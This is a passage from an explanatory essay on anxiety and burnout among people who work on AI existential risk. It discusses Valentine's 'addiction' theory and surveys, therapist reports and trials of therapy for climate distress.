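Valentine's mid-2025 follow-up, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, is more tentative. It again suggests that people project an inner agony onto the world, this time perhaps one from infancy, before they could speak. In this account, when they gather and agree how terrifying everything is, each feels heard but never comforted, so they have to express more alarm. Valentine wrote that he wasn't sure whether anything like this was happening on LessWrong, and that he wasn't picky about the details. He also described telling a facilitator at a retreat, in about 2015, that humanity was ignoring its real problems. The facilitator hadn't followed all of it but said Valentine seemed upset and offered him a hug, and he began to cry. The story helps explain why he believes the theory, but it is evidence about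 only one person.

### What could count against the theory

In the original post, Valentine imagined a reader asking about the real AI problem. He replied that the need to have this answered comes from the addiction, and called that a complete answer, though he then added a little more. He had already said that people protect the game by dissecting any attempt to name it. By this reasoning, a reader who asks this question is showing a symptom, and so is one who dissects the argument. One commenter pointed out that the same method would work on anything people care about. If a Red Sox fan is told that he is addicted to the suffering and that his body wants him to stop, the commenter argued, any disagreement becomes more proof of the addiction.

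Even if the need for an answer did come from addiction, the question would still have an answer, and a person deciding how to spend the next ten years needs it. Valentine's better point was a comparison between a world where humanity is heading for an AI catastrophe and one where people are projecting their terror onto the world and agreeing with one another about it. He said that even a sound argument for doom hardly helps to tell these apart. Such an argument doesn't show whether people are projecting, because terrified people can hold sound arguments. But it still bears on whether the catastrophe is coming, and both descriptions could be true at once.

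Valentine is franker about the difficulty in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, where he admits that if he is wrong, it might be hard to show it conclusively, and that people who are confident in their view of AI can sensibly ignore his idea as a distraction. He proposes that if the situation in January 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025, equally dire and always about to get worse, the community should stop and consider whether emotional work matters more than strategy. He took the date from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress.

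The first commenter thought the date was badly chosen. Most people the commenter knew with reasonably short forecasts considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and few expected anything terrible by 2028, so an uneventful 2028 would hardly count against their forecasts. Valentine himself had noticed that if the scenario didn't happen, people could say its publicity had averted it. An uneventful 2028 would also show at most that some forecasts were too early. It wouldn't show that buried pain was the cause, since people make forecasting errors for many reasons.

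### Readers who recognised themselves

Some readers said the post described them accurately. One wished they had read it in 2018, when they were spiralling badly, and felt they had escaped only by luck. Another said it closely described how they used to operate and would have been tremendously good advice, both for their wellbeing and for whether their work did good or harm. That reader no longer operated that way but still thought AI might kill everyone. A third had done a great deal of "ruminating-about-AI-risk-strategy-as-escapism" and said that being able to stop was key to making progress on the problem. But they had rarely managed to stop by looking inward. Instead, they had become more secure socially, noticed that their way of living was hurting them, and restrained themselves with strict rules. This third reader's experience supports Valentine's description of the problem more than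 his remedy.

A later reviewer had gone into full fight-or-flight when they first read Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity", for no reason they could see afterwards. They had only just found Valentine's post. They wished they had known the sentence about minutes a year earlier, and expected it to calm them the next time. They said only that the rest of the post, including the idea that people think about a problem as a defence, sounded plausible.

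People can have this experience without Valentine's explanation being right. One commenter knew two people in a similar spiral about the environment and thought their anxiety had come first. They felt terrible although their lives were going well, and instead of talking to a friend or seeing a doctor, they blamed humanity's destruction of the planet. This explanation flattered them, since it let them see themselves as caring people with a wide view, and it gave them an endless supply of upsetting news. The commenter agreed with Valentine that worrying about a cause hides the real trouble, but thought the trouble was ordinary anxiety or depression rather than an addiction to thinking.

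Other readers traced their dread to mortality. One understood death at five, dreaded it until about ten, and remarked that there had been no "gamemaster" and nothing epic about it. They escaped the dread mostly by learning to choose not to think about death, which is nearly the opposite of Valentine's remedy. They also suspected that their habit of not feeling the dread was now making it harder to think clearly about AI, and Valentine would presumably agree on that point.

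One commenter proposed testing the theory by giving two groups the same research problem, with one in "doom mode" and the other in "sober mode", and seeing which made more progress. It would be hard to put people into either state on request, and an afternoon of induced dread isn't much like years of it. The reviewer who had panicked suggested comparing the stress levels of people in AI safety with how effective they are, while noting that a correlation wouldn't settle the cause. Valentine welcomed tests but said these wouldn't quite test his claim. He thought delusion made people's work useless, on balance, for solving the actual problem, and that recurring bodily alarm was a sign of delusion. He didn't think stress made people bad at research as such. He said heart rate and skin response are easy to measure, but he knew of no way to measure whether someone's work on AI had helped, even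 in retrospect. The lack of such a measure also undermines his own claim that frightened people make things worse, since he would need one to know that.

Another commenter asked Valentine how to tell who was in the game, and suggested a list of a dozen or so signs that readers could check themselves against, to gather statistics. Someone replied by pointing to people Anna Salamon had described in an earlier essay. Over twelve years she had talked with a few hundred people who were coming to take drastic AI scenarios seriously, and some had stopped feeling entitled to rest or free time, or agonised over buying a hot cocoa. Her account covers more than one man's breakdown, but she describes how people were disrupted and doesn't attribute the disruption to an older pain.

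A reader set up a poll in the comments, asking whether people's experience resonated with what they thought Valentine was pointing at. Each answer was a separate comment, and voters were asked to mark agreement with only one so that anyone could count the votes. The poll could reach only people who read the comments. Its wording also left voters to decide what they were agreeing with, so a reader who had felt sick with worry about AI could vote yes without believing Valentine's claim about hidden pain.

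## What surveys and therapists report

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and related causes. He gave them a list of difficulties to choose from, so the results are easier to interpret than those of the poll on Valentine's post. He discussed the survey that June with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good.

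Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The median respondent chose six difficulties. The most common were trouble switching off from work (68%), impostor syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%), and anxiety or worry (54%). Just over half (52%) said that such difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Greenberg said this was because people can struggle a good deal without having such a disorder.

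In the survey, 29% of respondents chose hopelessness or depression, which were a single item, and 22% chose fear of death, whether their own or other people's. Only about 9% mentioned death when describing their difficulties in their own words. Loneliness (32%) and strained relationships (28%) were about as common as hopelessness, though someone who had read only the comments on Yudkowsky's post might have expected despair to come first. One respondent wrote that the world's need is effectively unlimited, so "no amount of work registers as enough", a complaint about guilt and overwork that someone campaigning against factory farming could also have made.

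The low figure for fear of death is hard to interpret because some respondents worked on animal welfare and didn't necessarily expect to die in an AI catastrophe. Greenberg gave no separate results for those working on AI.

### Who answered

Clearer Thinking recruited people for an anonymous survey through an open call on the EA Forum. The survey asked about the "psychological challenges" of high-impact work and what helps with them, so people who had such challenges had more reason to take part. If those who couldn't switch off were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, a true rate of about 41% would show up as 68%. Nobody knows the real ratio. Rodriguez (2026) gives the number of respondents as roughly 80 in her summary of the episode, and with a sample that size, chance alone would add an error of about ten percentage points either way.

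The call invited people who had left the work, whom surveys of this kind usually miss. But a couple of respondents complained that the survey gave them no way to say the work had improved their mental health. They had felt hopeless before they started, and having something to do had largely cured that.

Greenberg reported no breakdown by P(doom) or by whether people had read "Death With Dignity", and his team hadn't asked anyone the same questions before April 2022. The survey therefore can't show whether the post had any lasting effect on the field. Two older surveys covered effective altruists in general, so neither offers a baseline for people working on AI. *EA mental health survey results and analysis* drew on 303 people several years before the post and warned against taking its point estimates at face value. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* had 352 responses, but its organisers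 wanted to learn about the experiences of people who were struggling, not to measure how many there were.

Later surveys of the whole movement gave mixed results. *2023 EA mental health and productivity survey results* reported an average life satisfaction of 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the European Union in 2018. But Wise, Low and Darnell (2025), who work on community health at the Centre for Effective Altruism, pointed out in *Positive effects of EA on mental health* that most respondents to the larger 2022 EA Survey said their involvement in EA had been neutral or good for their mental health. They acknowledged that people who left after bad experiences were probably under-represented, and that they knew of no comparison between effective altruists and similar people outside the movement.

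These two results are compatible, since a person can be less satisfied than the average European and still be better off for having joined. The 2022 survey also found no significant difference between people focused on near-term causes and those focused on the long-term future, a group that includes many who worry about extinction. This is some evidence against the idea that focusing on existential risk is uniquely bad for people. But the question was about the effect of EA as a whole, so a supportive community could have made up for a frightening subject.

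An earlier, smaller survey in Australia and New Zealand focused on careers. Its organiser interviewed 35 people who worked on AI safety or wanted to, for about an hour each, and based a questionnaire on their answers. Of the 37 people who filled it in, 20 were still hoping to enter the field. Respondents rated obstacles on a scale from 0 to 5. The highest-rated were a lack of well-paid local jobs (3.11), a lack of mentors (3.03) and confusion about how much more they needed to learn (2.72). People in governance had more trouble finding jobs, while for those in technical research the main problem was the lack of mentors.

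Fourteen of the 36 people who answered a question about loneliness said they felt lonely or disconnected often or always while pursuing a career in the field. About 83% at least sometimes had negative feelings such as self-doubt or fear of failure. The organiser, who ran a group supporting local careers in the field, wrote that many of the interviews had a tinge of sadness. The questionnaire had no question about fear of extinction, so its results can't be used to rank that fear against unemployment. They do show that people in this field can be unhappy for reasons familiar in any competitive profession.

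### Ordinary overwork or the end of the world

A reader of an EA Forum post about Greenberg's survey made that argument, using a GPT model to find comparable figures for early-career academics, another group of ambitious young people who compete for status and have trouble leaving work behind.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
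| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42% of a group of Australian PhD students had frequent impostor thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of a group of Berlin doctoral researchers were severely or very severely lonely |
| Considering cutting back or leaving | 45% | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns |

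The academic figures come from very different studies. The journal *Nature* surveyed 6,320 PhD students for the first row and about 7,600 postdocs for the last. The Australian study had 302 participants. The Berlin study had 222, who answered during the COVID-19 pandemic. The 17% for anxiety comes from a meta-analysis of nine studies, with 15,626 PhD students in total.

The questions differ too. Ranking work–life balance among five concerns is easier than saying you can't switch off, and ticking "anxiety" on a list is much easier than scoring above a clinical threshold. The table therefore can't show which group is worse off, but it does show that rates of distress are also high among people whose work is unrelated to human extinction.

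The reader suspected that people in AI safety prefer to blame their distress on the exceptional importance of their work because this flatters them. On this view, their distress comes from long hours, perfectionism and uncertain careers, and mistaking the cause leads them to overlook ordinary remedies.

Someone replied that early-career academia is notorious for low pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If the rates are similar without those pressures, they argued, something else must be raising them in AI safety, perhaps the accumulated strain of thinking about catastrophe. They added that universities are a poor source of remedies because they have known about their own problem for decades without solving it.

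The first reader then questioned whether jobs in AI safety are secure. By one estimate, self-described AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025. People who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. The reader conceded that annual places and total staff aren't directly comparable. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and only 4–7% more recently. When it followed up 18 people five months after their extended fellowships, about three were unemployed. Some fellowships pay well, but fellows may have to reapply for funding every few months, while postdocs usually have funding for a year or more.

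This answers the claim that AI safety lacks the stresses of academia. As the reader acknowledged, it doesn't show that the subject adds no stress of its own, because two groups can reach similar rates for different reasons. Settling that would require comparing people in the field who have equally secure jobs but very different P(doom), and nobody has published such a comparison.

The two explanations also overlap. A program manager who had worked with many people in the field suggested that burnout can be high even among those who don't work the longest hours, because the stakes always give them a reason to keep working. In a survey, trouble switching off would then look like an ordinary workplace problem, even though the belief about catastrophe was partly causing it. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety workers also live together, someone can leave their desk and still hear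 about AI at lunch, at home and at parties.

### A constant state of alarm

Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described a typical course that can begin with excitement at learning of an important problem that few others take seriously. Rodriguez remembered feeling this excitement herself. Later, some people enter a chronic, low-grade state of emergency in which they check the news compulsively and feel that they can't slow down. After some years this can turn into burnout or a cycle of sprinting and crashing, and some people come to think that nothing they do will matter.

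These symptoms fit Valentine's account of the loop, but they don't confirm that an older pain drives it. The therapists' reports are available only second-hand and without numbers, and therapists see only people who seek help, so the reports are better evidence of what the distress is like than of how common it is.

Greenberg thought that a standard exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy fails in these cases. Someone upset because a friend hasn't texted back may be thinking that the friend no longer likes them. A therapist asks them to list the evidence for and against, and they often feel better once they see how weak the case is. A person who has studied AI risk for years has already weighed the evidence and concluded that the danger is real, so the exercise leads them back to the same place. A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety gave a disguised example of a client whose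 previous therapist had treated her fear as irrational. She became more anxious and felt that even her therapist didn't understand her. Inside Climate News' *In the Developing Field of Climate Psychology, ‘Eco-Anxiety’ Is a Rational Response* reported that some therapists had met the same problem with climate change, where showing patients that they are "catastrophizing" isn't enough.

Greenberg's objection applies to the belief that AI is dangerous, but not to every thought that comes with it. He told Rodriguez that anyone certain of doom is overconfident, and when she described feeling guilty for not working more, he asked whether an 80-hour week was a moral requirement. The exercise of examining a belief in this way may still work on "I must never rest", even for someone with a very high P(doom).

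He explained constant news-checking differently. A friend of his is terrified of flying but flies often. The friend studies the weather beforehand and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe if he checks obsessively. Rodriguez noted that flying really is safe and existential risks aren't, but said that reading every update doesn't make anyone safer either. Greenberg suggested choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest, and guessed that at least 97% of stressful articles merely remind people of a danger they already knew about.

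He also recommended acceptance, meaning that people stop telling themselves this can't be happening but keep trying to prevent it. He compared them to a patient who will probably die but can still improve the odds. Ruby took a similar idea from acceptance and commitment therapy, though Greenberg thought some people would do better with an ideal of courage.

### Evidence on treatment and support

The remedies that respondents were most likely to call the most helpful, if they had tried them, were therapy, medication and talking to friends and family. Many said they would advise newcomers to work at a sustainable pace, keep friends outside the community and act on early signs of burnout. These answers are useful as accounts of experience, but they can't show how the same people would have fared without the help.

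In 2023 Rethink Wellbeing, a charity that grew out of effective altruism, ran an eight-week online course based on CBT for 42 effective altruists in seven groups. Their mental health improved on average, and they reported five to nine more productive hours a week. The charity said the evidence "might not be causal" and planned a randomised trial for 2024. People tend to sign up for such a course when they feel worse than usual, so many would have felt better eight weeks later anyway.

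The trial that the charity registered for 2024 wouldn't have solved this. Rethink Wellbeing's *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of a Guided Online Self-Help Program* (2024) was designed to compare four versions of the programme with about 150 participants, who would choose their own version. One version replaced the group with a single partner, and another offered fewer guided sessions. Because no group would go without the programme, nobody could tell how much of the improvement was due to it if all four groups improved.

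The course, now called the CBT Lab, puts five or six people in a group with a trained volunteer, supervised by a clinical psychologist. Participants pay what they can, including nothing. For its 2023–2025 courses, with 160 participants, the charity reported a 20–30% reduction in symptoms of anxiety and depression and completion rates of 85–95%, according to *Deliver mental-health outcomes similar to 1:1 psychotherapy*. The repeated result makes it less likely that the first group's improvement was a fluke, but a before-and-after comparison still can't show how participants would have fared without the course. It is also unclear how many of the people who need such services use them. The charity says that 74% of effective altruists with poor mental health have unmet needs, yet a coach with nearly five years' experience had received only about a dozen enquiries from the community, not counting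 those at conferences.

Researchers have run randomised trials on climate distress, which is the closest parallel because the threat is also real and largely outside one person's control. *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* (Lindhe, Berg and colleagues, 2024) summarises a Swedish pilot in which 30 people received eight weeks of online therapy while another 30 waited. The course materials taught people to cope with their feelings and act on their values, and explicitly avoided questioning the reality or size of the climate crisis.

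After eight weeks, the treated group scored better than the waiting group by 0.87 standard deviations on depression, 0.76 on stress and 0.79 on climate distress, which are moderate to large effects. The groups didn't differ significantly on general anxiety or on how much they did for the environment. Many of Yudkowsky's critics and admirers fear that people who feel calmer will stop trying. The trial found no sign of that, though with 60 people it could easily have missed a modest drop in environmental action. People on a waiting list also know they aren't getting treatment yet, which can exaggerate the benefit.

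Lindhe and colleagues later interviewed nine participants. Many still felt much the same about climate change but handled the feeling differently. One described a "sober concern" in place of her earlier "doomsday panic". The interviewer had helped write the course and had treated some of the participants, which may have made them reluctant to criticise it. Even so, the participants describe what many LessWrong readers were looking for, a way to keep believing the forecast without panicking. It is unknown whether the same course would work for people who expect everyone to die within a decade.

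Taking action also may not calm everyone, though it did calm some of Greenberg's respondents. *A randomized controlled trial of the effect of a nature-based intervention* (Glynn, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) tested a programme meant to make teenagers more capable of helping the environment. Participants' capability scores rose by 8.2 points compared with the control group, but their eco-anxiety scores also rose, by 7.2 points. The teenagers who gained the most capability also tended to become the most anxious.
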